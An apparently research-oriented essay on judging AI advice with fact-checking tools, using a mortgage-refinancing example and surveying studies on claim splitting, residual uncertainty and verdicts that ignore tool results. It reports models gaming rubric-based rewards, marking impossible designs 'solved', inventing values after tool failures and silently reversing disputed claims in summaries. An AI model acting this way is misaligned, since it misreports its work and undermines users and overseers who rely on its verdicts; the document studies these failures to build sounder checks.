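Suppose a homeowner owes $300,000 at 7%, has 20 years left to pay and wants to own her house outright when she retires in 20 years. An assistant advises her to replace the mortgage with a new 30-year loan at 6%, and a simulator predicts:

> The new loan has $6,000 in fees and no charge for early repayment. It lowers her monthly payment from $2,325.90 to $1,798.65, so the savings cover the fees within a year. She will make every payment for the next two years. Because she has more money each month, she will stop borrowing on her credit card. She will feel more secure, and she will be better off than if she had kept the old loan.

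| Claim | Class | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The new loan has $6,000 in fees | Present fact | The lender's written offer |
| It has no charge for early repayment | Present fact | The lender's written offer |
| Her current payment is $2,325.90 | Present fact | Her latest statement |
| Her new payment will be $1,798.65 | Calculation | A loan calculator |
| The savings cover the fees within a year | Calculation | A loan calculator |
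| She will make every payment for two years | Forecast | The lender's records in two years |
| She will stop borrowing on her credit card | Forecast | Her card statements |
| The lower payment will be the reason she stops | Cannot be settled | Nothing, since nobody will see what she would have done with the old loan |
| She will feel more secure | Cannot be settled | Nothing, unless someone asks her later |
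| She will be better off than with the old loan | Cannot be settled | Nothing, for the same reason as the credit card |

A claim's class depends on the available data as well as its wording. The claim about her credit card is a useful forecast only if the developer will see her statements. "She will feel more secure" would also become a forecast if she were surveyed about it next year.

The first five claims are all true, but the advice is bad for this homeowner. If she makes only the required payments, she will still owe about $162,000 on the day she retires. A 20-year loan at the same rate would have lowered her payment by $177 and ended by the time she retires. A judge that approved the advice because every checked claim passed would be wrong. Checking those claims more carefully wouldn't help, because none of them is about when the loan ends.

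### FActScore and SAFE

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) scores text claim by claim to measure how often language models make things up. Three systems wrote biographies, which annotators divided into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each. The annotators then checked each statement against Wikipedia. The score is the share of statements that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before answering, scored 71.5%.

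Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also automated the process. One language model splits the text into claims, a program retrieves Wikipedia passages, and another model decides whether the passages support each claim. For each of the three systems, the best automated version came within two points of the human score. But these scores are averages over many biographies, so wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims partly cancel out. Such errors would cancel less reliably when scoring a single piece of advice, which contains far fewer claims.

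SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks claims against Google search results instead of the single Wikipedia page. It splits the text into claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense by itself, and drops the irrelevant ones. It then runs up to five searches for each remaining claim and checks whether the results support it. The fact-checking tool that Findeis and colleagues gave their judge is a version of SAFE without the relevance step, because they consider any false statement relevant when comparing two answers.

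*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods, along with its own method, BAFE, against the majority view of three people who could search the whole internet. The comparison used 786 claims from biographies. BAFE tries Wikipedia first and searches Google only if that fails.

| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
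|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

FActScore did worst mainly because it checked each claim against only one page. It rejected the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because the page it used, about one of the film's actors, didn't mention him.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) audited VeriScore, a later method that extracts only claims it considers verifiable. Where two human annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A judge should therefore distinguish claims that a source contradicts from claims for which it found no evidence. Missing evidence will be common in predictions about one person, because documents such as their loan statement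 aren't on the web.

Min and colleagues chose biographies because their method assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions are reasonable for a date of birth but much less so for mortgage advice.

### How splitting changes the score

Language models rarely misstate a text when they split it into claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 extracted claims, only one of which misrepresented the original. It is harder to decide how finely to split the text and what to leave out.

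*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) compares four methods for extracting factual claims from Microsoft Copilot's answers. People judged that 63% of the sentences in those answers contained a factual claim. The paper's own method, Claimify, first removes unverifiable content, then resolves ambiguous wording, and then splits the sentence into claims. If a sentence is still ambiguous in context, Claimify extracts nothing from it.

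| Method | Claims extracted | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable content captured | Unverifiable content left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

The last two columns matter most for sorting the parts of a prediction. SAFE turned nearly three quarters of the unverifiable content into claims, so it would send "she will feel more secure" to a search engine. VeriScore avoided this but missed 44% of the checkable content. Claimify best balanced leaving out unverifiable content with keeping what could be checked, but its developers also designed the test.

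Dividing a prediction into more claims can change its score even when its errors stay the same. Suppose a prediction contains a true claim, that the payment will fall by $527, and a false claim, that there are no fees. It scores 50%. A finer method might divide the true claim into "she has a mortgage", "the mortgage has a monthly payment", "the payment will fall" and "the fall is $527". The score rises to 80%, although the prediction is still wrong about the fees.

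Some systems avoid this by accepting a passage only if every claim in it passes, but splitting the passage finely then makes them too strict. If a checker recognises each true claim 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will accept a fully true passage 66% of the time when there are eight claims and 31% of the time when there are 23. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that averaged about eight claims in tests and led to more accurate verdicts than FActScore's, which averaged about 23 (a macro-F1 of 71.8 against 65.5, where 100 is perfect). VeriScore also extracted about eight claims but reached only 69.8, so the number of claims isn't the only thing that matters. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that splitting doesn't help consistently, and that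 its effect depends on the checker and the length of the text.

Splitting can also remove context that a claim needs. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, John Smith supports government regulations in a podcast about electric cars. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" could be judged false because he opposes regulation of healthcare. When they added the missing context and searched again, the verdict changed for roughly one claim in eight with every method, though some of these changes may reflect different search results.

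The same method can split a text into different claims each time it runs. Amatya and colleagues ran the same scoring twice and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. A judge comparing two pieces of advice should therefore treat a small difference in scores as noise.

### Causes, omissions and emphasis

A text can mislead even if every claim in it is true. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) split 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events, changed the order of events in each and had a language model write a smooth new version. In one story, a man is violent towards his girlfriend, who leaves him and later goes out with someone else. In the reordered version, her evening out seems to provoke the violence.

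Zheng and colleagues then measured how often each evaluator scored a true version above a reordered one, where guessing gives 50%. FActScore scored 50.5%. GPT-4o-mini, the same model FActScore used in this test, had the best result, 64.2%, when it read the whole text at once. Newer models would probably do better at this, but a checker that looks at each claim separately can't detect a change of order, however good the model is. Their own method also checks the order of events, and did over 8% better than the other claim-by-claim methods.

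Checking the order only partly solves the problem for advice, because the homeowner may refinance and then stop using her credit card for some other reason, such as a pay rise. Magomere and colleagues have the model identify causal and other relations before it splits a sentence, so that the claims preserve them. The eighth claim in the table keeps the word "because" in this way. The judge still can't verify that claim, but the causal link is now explicit instead of being implied by two checkable claims.

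Omissions are harder to notice, since there is no claim to check. Min and colleagues quote a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. One remedy is to list what a good answer should contain before reading it. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs*, build such lists by searching repeatedly for relevant passages and extracting short facts from them. They mark each fact "vital" or "okay", and a small model decides whether the answer supports it fully, partly or not at all. The score is

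(sum of weight × support) / (sum of weights).

For the homeowner, the vital items might be the new payment, the total cost and the date the loan ends, each with a weight of 1, while the early repayment charge might have a weight of 0.5. The prediction covers only the payment and the charge, so it scores 1.5/3.5, or 43%, although all its checked claims are true. The weights also restore some of the emphasis lost when every claim counts equally. The list of items has to draw on the conversation as well as on documents, because a mortgage guide won't include the homeowner's retirement date.

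An assistant in training can learn to exploit such lists. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini to check its answers against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met. The share that three stronger judges all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger checker, GPT-OSS-120B, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

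In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. A criterion such as "gives the end date and the debt at retirement" should therefore be split in two. Even with a better checker, the trained model's answers were more complete than the original's but less correct, concise and relevant. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the list of criteria and the original when they didn't.

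### The arithmetic of partial checking

Suppose a judge's score for a piece of advice has an error with two sources, the claims it can check at once (C) and the residual (R). If the two errors are independent, their variances add up. Let C account for 60% of the variance and R for 40%, and suppose tools remove 90% of C's share:

remaining variance = 0.1 × 60% + 40% = 46%.

The variance has fallen by 54%, but the typical size of an error is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. Since √0.46 ≈ 0.68, the typical error has fallen by only 32%. Perfect tools would bring the reduction to 37%, because √0.40 ≈ 0.63. The residual now accounts for 40/46, or 87%, of the remaining variance, so a developer would gain little from a more accurate calculator.

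If the errors are correlated, the total variance is

C + R + 2ρ√(C × R),

where ρ is the correlation between them. The table keeps the same 60:40 ratio and assumes that ρ stays the same after the tools have done their work.

| Correlation (ρ) | Fall in variance | Fall in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 36% |
| 0 | 54% | 32% |
| −0.5 | 40% | 23% |
| −0.8 | 2% | 1% |

The correlation is positive if, for example, a simulator that favours the advice overstates both the savings and the homeowner's satisfaction. It is negative if the simulator overstates the savings but underestimates how well she will manage her money. These two errors partly cancel, so correcting only the savings leaves nothing to offset the other error. With a correlation of −0.8, the tools would barely improve the final score, even though they fixed nearly all the checked claims.

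There is little direct evidence on how large these correlations are. In the biographies that Zhao and colleagues studied, errors in neighbouring claims had a correlation of about 0.1, and errors in claims further apart were almost uncorrelated. But facts in a biography are mostly separate, while a wrong interest rate causes errors in the payment, the savings and the conclusions drawn from them.

The calculation also assumes that the errors don't change, but training favors answers that score well. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect checkers, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the model can learn to trigger can stop its progress or make it collapse. An overrated residual is an error of the second kind if the assistant can learn which advice leads to it. A 32% reduction measured before training may therefore be smaller afterwards.

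Training can also make a good tool look bad. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, consider a checker for one of two things that an answer must get right. Suppose it ranks a good answer above one with a calculation error 95% of the time, but can only guess when the failure lies elsewhere. If q is the share of failures that lie elsewhere, its measured accuracy is

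(1 − q) × 95% + q × 50%.

This gives 86% when q is 0.2. As the assistant learns to calculate correctly, q might rise to 0.9, and the same checker would score 54.5%. If a developer then replaced it with whatever best predicted overall success, the replacement could be worse at checking calculations. The developer can prevent this by keeping a set of known calculation errors for testing.

### What to do with the residual

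Suppose a judge compares two pieces of advice for someone in debt who regularly overspends. Refinancing gets 4 points for checked benefits and an estimated 3 for the residual. A plan to control spending gets 1 point for checked benefits and an estimated 7 for the residual. Each residual estimate could be wrong by 4 points either way.

| Treatment of the residual | Refinancing | Spending plan | Preferred |
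|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the estimate | 7 | 8 | Spending plan |
| Drop it | 4 | 1 | Refinancing |
| Discount it by half | 5.5 | 4.5 | Refinancing |
| Report a range | 3 to 11 | 4 to 12 | Neither |

Systems that aim for factual text often drop the part of a prediction that can't be checked. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) treats unverifiable claims as unsupported when it sets a threshold for filtering claims. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) train a model with a reward of 1 for each correct claim and a penalty of 0.6 for every claim, correct or not. A claim with a 70% chance of being right therefore adds 0.1 to the reward on average, while one with a 30% chance subtracts 0.3, so the model learns to leave out doubtful claims.

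That makes sense for a biography, where omitting a doubtful detail does little harm. But a model trained this way would learn not to write "she will default" about a homeowner with a 30% chance of defaulting, and the judge needs to know about that risk. The simulator should instead write "she has a 30% chance of defaulting", which the developer can test later with the Brier score.

Dropping the residual also rewards a simulator for being vague. If eight of its ten checkable claims are true, it scores 80%. Replacing the two false claims with "her finances should become more manageable", which nobody can check, raises the score to 100%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) saw a related effect in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. When they rewarded a model only for the share of its claims that were true, its answers became much shorter and less detailed.

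Rewarding detail as well can lead to padding. Chen and colleagues describe a model that answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying he was an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. They therefore added a third reward for answers that another model preferred to the original model's answer. The full reward is

F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if preferred, otherwise 0),

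where F is the number of supported claims, T is the total number of claims, and λ and μ are weights. With this reward, they report 23 percentage points fewer false claims and 23% more supported ones, with no loss of helpfulness. When Amatya and colleagues repeated the training for about a tenth as long, they didn't reproduce these gains, and the reward still rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims.

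For a consequence judge, a fixed list of outcomes works better against both vagueness and padding. If the list includes "debt at retirement" and the prediction gives no figure for it, the judge records a missing answer. Facts that aren't on the list don't raise the score. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) also recommends reporting how specific a system's claims are alongside how many are supported, because a weak system can look trustworthy by being vague.

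The assistant's incentives differ from the simulator's because the assistant chooses the advice. Dropping the residual favours advice whose benefits are easy to calculate, as would ranking "partial" verdicts below "verified" ones. If the judge accepts the residual as stated, the assistant gets more reward for advice whose benefits nobody can check, such as a career change that the simulator predicts will be fulfilling.

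A discount reduces both problems, but it should depend on how accurate the estimates have been. If the simulator's errors are unrelated to the true effects, the best weight for an estimate is

variance of the true effects / (variance of the true effects + variance of the errors).

When these variances are equal, the weight is one half. The judge should then move each estimate halfway towards the average for that kind of advice, rather than towards zero as in the table. If the average residual is 5 points for spending plans and 1 point for refinancing, the estimates become 6 and 2, and the spending plan ranks first by 7 points to 6. Estimating these averages requires real outcomes, at least for the forecasts.

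Discounting the claims that the simulator hedges would be simpler but unreliable. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge, and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Liu and Wang trained a model to give a numerical confidence for each claim, which raised a similar measure from 0.54 to 0.67 on one test set. That is still too weak to decide which parts of a prediction to trust.

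Reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single number when the evidence can't show which of two pieces of advice is better, and DPO can skip such pairs. PPO needs a single number, so the developer has to choose a point in the range. Choosing the top favours speculative advice, while choosing the bottom favours predictable advice and might produce an assistant that tells everyone to stay in their current job. Penalising wide ranges can reward the simulator for making them too narrow, so someone should check how often real outcomes fall inside them.

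The judge can also pass the residual to a person, who is most useful when the question is about values. Only the homeowner can say how much she would give up each month to own her house at retirement. But people can't know the future either, and an outside rater who reads a persuasive prediction may make the same mistakes as one who reads persuasive advice. People's time is also limited, so the judge should ask only when the residual could reverse the result. In the example, refinancing leads by 3 points on checked benefits and trails by 4 on the residual, so a person should decide. If its checked lead were 13 points, it would lead by 9 overall, and even errors of 4 points in both residual estimates couldn't change the winner.

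## When the written verdict departs from the evidence

A tool improves a judgement only if the judgement follows the tool's result. For the homeowner who wants to be debt-free at retirement, a calculator can correctly return a remaining debt of $162,000. The judge can cite that figure in its explanation and still give the verdict "meets her goal". A training program uses only the verdict, so the correct calculation has no effect on what the assistant learns.

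### Beams loaded beyond collapse

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, studied this failure with engineering problems that have a definite answer. Some describe a steel beam on three supports that has to carry a stated load. Others describe a turbine disk that has to spin at a stated speed. Two separate solvers calculated the load at which each beam collapses and the speed at which each disk bursts. Yang and Wang then placed the stated load or speed at a chosen distance from that limit:

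margin = (stated value / limit) − 1.

For example, one beam collapses at 1.701 times its listed loads, but the load given in the problem is 2.211 times those loads. This is 30% above the collapse load (2.211/1.701 − 1), so the design is impossible.

Each beam problem asks for four quantities. Three don't depend on the stated load, so they have valid answers even when the design is impossible. The fourth is the bending moment that remains in the beam after the stated load is removed. It has no value if the beam would have collapsed under that load. The model has to give the whole reply one label, "solved" or "cannot solve". The usual prompt didn't warn that some designs were impossible.

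Yang and Wang tested 12 models with 4,860 calls in October 2026. They counted a reply as a rejection if its label was "cannot solve" or if it left out a required answer. In separate questions, the models calculated only the limit. The last column shows how many of these ten limits each model calculated precisely enough to detect the violation.

| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) | Valid designs rejected (of 38) | Limits calculated precisely (of 10) |
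|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20 | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 20 | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 19 | 17 | 0 | 10 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 18 | 17 | 0 | 10 |
| Fable 5.1 | 15 | 17 | 0 | 10 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3 | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 17 | 0 | 10 |
| Opus 5 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 9 |

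Opus 5 failed to reject 19 of the 20 impossible beams, including some loaded 10% or 30% beyond collapse. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this, because every model's median error in calculating the limits was at most 0.014%, about 700 times smaller than a 10% violation. Gemini 4 Argon scored low for a different reason. For 15 of the 17 beams it missed, the call returned no answer, mostly because time ran out.

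Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash together accepted 74 impossible designs. In 27 cases, all from the two Opus models, the model gave a limit below the stated load or speed, and often added that the design was impossible, but still chose the label "solved". In another 29, the answer fitted a changed problem, such as a beam with a stronger section at its middle support. The other 18 replies showed no sign that the model had compared the design with its limit.

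Unclear wording partly explains why Opus 5 at first rejected none of the 20 impossible beams. The beam's cross-section changes at the middle support, and standard theory uses the weaker side, but the original text didn't state this rule. When Yang and Wang added it and declared all the data exact, Opus 5 rejected five of the beams. It still accepted the other 15, although in 13 of those cases it wrote that the load was impossible.

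The problem has almost disappeared on this test with the newest models. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs in a larger set, including some only 0.01% beyond the limit. GPT-6-Astra rejected 69, and none of the three rejected a valid design. But developers may prefer a cheaper judge for training, and a small model such as Haiku 5.5 still missed most of the impossible beams.

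### Changing the tool, the wording and the question

Opus 5 accepted 28 of the 38 impossible designs both with and without a Python tool. In 22 of the 28 cases where it had the tool and accepted the design, its own code had printed a limit below the stated value. For one beam with a stated load factor of 2.273, the code printed collapse limits of 2.251 for the weaker section and 2.307 for the stronger. Opus 5 used the stronger section, noted that the weaker one would make the fourth question "unattainable", and labelled the reply "solved". The original wording left some room for this choice, but a program that reads only the label would miss this caveat.

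Changing the instructions had mixed effects. Under the ordinary prompt, the model should answer "cannot solve" if it cannot give a valid answer. In a new run on the original beams, Opus 5 rejected three of 20 with this wording, 10 when told to decline if *any* requested quantity had no valid value, and 14 when each quantity had its own label. On new designs, separate labels led to four more rejected beams than a single label did, but fewer rejected disks.

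Under another prompt, a correct answer scored one point, a wrong one lost nine and "cannot solve" scored zero. Opus 5 then rejected all 18 impossible disks, up from nine, without rejecting any valid design. But Haiku 5.5 rejected 16 of 20 valid beams under the same prompt.

Opus 5 rejected 18 of 20 impossible beams when asked for all four quantities, and 14 of 20 when asked for only the fourth. A plausible explanation for the original failure is that a model labels the reply "solved" to avoid throwing away the three valid answers, but then it should reject more often when there are fewer valid answers to lose.

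Asking only whether the beam could carry the load or the disk could reach the speed worked much better. Opus 5 accepted 21 of 40 new impossible designs when it had to give full answers under a single label, but rejected all 40 when asked only this simpler question. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all 20 of the impossible beams it received. Neither model rejected a valid design. GPT-6-Luna was less reliable, rejecting 14 of 20 impossible disks.

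Giving the model the limit was almost as effective. Yang and Wang added a short reference sheet to the full problem that gave the certified limit and stated whether the design was above or below it. Models then rejected 79 of 80 impossible designs with a single label, and all 80 with a label for each quantity. Because the sheet contained both a number and the word "above" or "below", the experiment can't show which the models used. The sheet also didn't fix false alarms. GPT-6-Luna rejected at least half of the valid disks even when the sheet stated that their speed was below the limit.

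These results come from two kinds of problem, each with a single limit. Only three models answered the feasibility question or received the reference sheet. No human checked the classification of the replies, though a second model agreed with it on 83 of 94. Because each question was a separate call, the results can't show whether Opus 5 had noticed the violation when it wrote a full answer that didn't mention it.

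Yang and Wang found the same conflict across a wider range of problems in an earlier study, *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026). Three recent models failed to reject a total of 12 impossible designs. In 11 of the 12 replies, the model stated the flaw, answered a corrected problem and reported the original as solved. In five of those 11, the model mentioned the correction only in the prose, outside the fields that software reads.

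Models used as judges can make the same mistake. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a test of models that grade students' mathematics, describes two cases in which the grader named the student's key error but still gave too high a mark. In *CausalT5k* (2026), older models such as GPT-4o recognised the flaw in a causal argument in 77–91% of cases, but in roughly half of all cases their final answer didn't follow from the flaw they had named. Predicting the effects of advice depends on causal arguments, so a judge could write "this may be due to something else" and still give the advice full credit.

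### Ignored results in mathematics

*When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) looks for cases where models that solve mathematics problems with Python ignore the results of their code. One problem asks for the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The code returned the correct answer, 17, but the model had reached 18 in its own reasoning and answered 18.

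A language model audited more than 32,000 solutions like this one. In 40–60% of the wrong answers, the reasoning and the code disagreed, and in over half of those cases the solving model kept the result of its reasoning. The code was sometimes wrong too, but for every combination of four models and four sets of problems, at least 15% of the errors came from ignoring a correct code result. The instructions may have contributed, since the prompt for SimpleTIR, one of the four models, allowed it to "choose to believe or not believe" the result of its code.

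Their remedy uses the model's confidence in its own code. As a language model writes, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. For each position in the code, the method takes the highest of these probabilities, and then it calculates the geometric mean over all n positions:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

The geometric mean is sensitive to a few low-probability tokens. If nine tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.60, the confidence is 0.94. If the confidence is at least 0.96, the system adds a sentence to the model's reasoning telling it to believe the result. If it is lower, as in this example, the system adds a sentence suggesting that the model improve the code or reconsider its reasoning.

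This raised average accuracy on five sets of problems by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest gain, for ReTool-32B, was from 61.7% to 69.2%. Any threshold from 0.93 to 0.98 worked about as well. Accuracy fell when the threshold was so low that the model always relied on its code.

The method is less suitable for a consequence judge. Xu and colleagues tested it only on open models of up to 32 billion parameters, and only with code. It needs token probabilities, which commercial providers may not supply. If the model uses an existing loan calculator, it writes no new code in which to measure its confidence, though a developer could measure its confidence in the inputs it extracts. A model can also be confident in code that answers the wrong question, as GPT-5.4 was when it set up the wrong chemistry problem.

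### Sources that do not support the text

When the tool is a search engine, the equivalent failure is citing a real page that doesn't support the sentence next to it. This differs from misjudging conflicting news reports because the error is in how the text describes a source the model has already found.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked citations in research reports by 14 models. For the 11 commercial models, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. Some of these failures may come from the scoring method, which counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence was uncertain and applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage.

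Longer searches made the citations worse. As the limit on tool calls rose from two to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Yet thorough search gave more accurate forecasts in *FutureSim*, so limiting the search could deprive a judge of useful evidence. It would be better to let the judge search widely and then compare the few claims that decide the verdict with the original passages.

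Some citation errors would be noticed only by a careful reader. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) describes a report that cited a real Chinese appeal judgment to show that a court had treated a family property arrangement as a gift contract. One of the parties had claimed this, but the court had reasoned that the clause could not be read as a gift contract on its own. Checking that the case existed and concerned family property would not have caught the error.

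Many errors arise when models rewrite each other's notes. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced such errors through AI-Q, Nvidia's open-source research system. Passages that the system copied word for word from a single page lost important context only 3.8% of the time. In notes a model wrote from several sources, 71% of the sentences that needed a citation had an unsupported claim or a citation error.

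Hirsch and colleagues then gave the report-writing model the copied passages instead of the notes. The share of claims with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the share of citations that supported their claims rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. The first gain is only slightly larger than the standard error of about four points. Simply telling the model not to use uncited information raised the share of adequately cited claims by the same amount.

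Paraphrasing can be more reliable than this. In another system, MS-Agent, only 0.9% of sampled sentences had errors when a model summarised one document at a time. The risk seems to come largely from combining sources and from using weaker models to do it.

Summaries can also change a source because the model disagrees with it. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for one claim, which the model was likely to agree with in one version and disagree with in the other. All 22 model versions tested were less faithful when they disagreed, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but on sensitive topics it openly refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim only 1.3% of the time. One version of Tulu 3, an open model, silently reversed the claim in 46.9% of its summaries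 on such topics.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning widened the gap in some large models, from 26 to 41 points for Llama-3.1-70B. Instructions to be faithful didn't solve the problem either.

Many of the disputed claims were false, so the model's view was often more accurate than the document. A judge still needs an accurate account of a source to decide whether to trust it. Otherwise, if a new trial contradicts older medical guidance, the judge may read a summary in which the trial confirms the guidance, and the search will have provided no new information.

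### Binding the verdict to the result

Based on the feasibility experiment, it may help to ask a separate question about each fact that could decide the verdict. For the homeowner, this might be "Will she have repaid the loan by the time she retires?" The model could answer yes or no in a separate call before making the wider assessment. Yang and Wang suggest the same order for engineering software, but advise testing whether the extra question catches flaws that full answers miss and whether it wrongly rejects valid designs.

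A program should then copy the tool's results into fixed fields, and models should write only the parts that need judgement.

| Field | Filled by | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Did the calculator return a usable result? | Program | Yes |
| Debt at retirement | Loan calculator | $162,000 |
| Highest debt she accepts at retirement | Model, quoting her message | $0 |
| Requirement met? | Program | No |
| Verdict | Program | Fails |
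| Explanation | Model | "She would still owe about $162,000 when she retires." |

The first field matters because a model may invent a value when a tool returns nothing useful. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 questions that it could answer only with a tool, and made every tool call fail. In 14.1% of its replies, the model asserted a value it didn't have or gave a false reason for having none. This happened 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success but had blanked out the value, and never when the tool reported an error. Requiring the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering cut the overall rate to 0.87%. A program can make the same check, but it has to look for a usable value rather than rely on the tool's report of success.

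Even if a model fills in the fields correctly, the verdict it writes may not follow from them. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Breaking the Chain*, using tasks in which a fixed rule turns a checklist or similar record into a decision. In one task, a model marks a chemistry answer against a list of points, and the marks add up to a grade. The researchers changed some entries and asked for the decision again. On three of the four tasks, decisions matched the record 18–23 percentage points less often, on average, when they had to match both before and after the change.

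Stronger instructions had inconsistent effects. Telling Qwen-3 8B to treat the record as the ultimate truth raised the share of cases that passed both checks from 52% to 63% in chemistry grading but lowered it from 31% to 21% in fact-checking. When the model passed the record to a tool that calculated the decision, the gap fell below three points in most cases. These were open models with reasoning switched off, so newer models may follow the record better. But a program that applies the rule will always follow it and needs almost no compute.

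For requirements that the advice must meet, the program can override the judge as follows:

- If the tool returned no usable result, mark the requirement "unchecked".
- If the advice breaks the limit for every plausible set of inputs, the verdict is "fails", whatever the judge wrote.
- If it breaks the limit for only some of them, report that the verdict depends on the inputs.
- Otherwise, leave the verdict to the judge.

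The third rule prevents small input errors from deciding the score. In Yang and Wang's main set, every beam up to 3% beyond its limit could become possible if the printed measurements were slightly rounded, but beams 10% or more beyond their limits stayed impossible at every combination of rounded values tried.

An override can also make a wrong result more harmful, because the judge can no longer disagree with it. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) shows that models can already trust tools too much. Agents given altered results sometimes questioned them and mentioned the correct value, but still presented the altered value to the user without a warning. A developer should therefore reserve the override for tools that people have validated on similar cases, and have the program check that each input matches a quotation from the conversation.

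The override should also apply only to real limits. A 4.8% yearly risk of stroke is an estimate to weigh against other outcomes, so a program can copy it into the score but shouldn't use it to reject advice. Meeting a limit shouldn't raise the score, since the residual may still make the advice bad.

### Altering a result to see if the verdict moves

A developer can find out whether a judge uses a tool by changing the tool's result and keeping everything else the same. Suppose the lender won't approve a monthly payment above a certain limit, which a lookup tool returns. The homeowner's new payment would be $1,798.65, and the assistant advises her to apply. The real limit is $2,000, so the application can proceed. The developer runs the judge with the real limit and three invented ones, and gets these results:

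| Limit returned | Payment compared with limit | Correct verdict | Judge's explanation | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 (real) | 10% below | Can proceed | Within the limit | Can proceed |
| $1,850 | 3% below | Can proceed | Within the limit | Can proceed |
| $1,750 | 3% above | Fails | Slightly over the limit | Can proceed |
| $1,600 | 12% above | Fails | Over the limit | Can proceed |

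This judge would look reliable if tested only with the real limit. With invented limits, its explanation follows the tool's output but its verdict doesn't, as in many of Opus 5's replies. A program should therefore set the verdict.

Other patterns would need different repairs. If the explanation also stayed at "within the limit", the judge would be misreading the result or not using it. If only the $1,600 limit changed the verdict, the judge would be tolerating small violations. Fable 5.1 did this on one set of beams, accepting all six that were 0.03% over the limit and rejecting all six that were 0.1% over. The test needs limits both above and below the payment to detect a judge that answers "fails" in every row.

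The altered result should be something the judge can't work out another way. The debt at retirement would be a poor choice, because a capable model could recalculate it from the loan's terms and correctly distrust the altered figure. *CodeV* (2025) altered the images that a tool returned to models, and the final answer changed in only 8–10% of cases for its own system and 1–5% for others. But the models could sometimes reach the same answer without the tool's images, so an unchanged answer didn't prove that they had ignored the tool.

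Somov and colleagues saw the same effect in a task where models traced a short program step by step. Qwen-3 32B's answer matched its own trace 66% of the time, but matched both the original and the altered trace only 24% of the time. The model could still read the program and calculate the answer directly.

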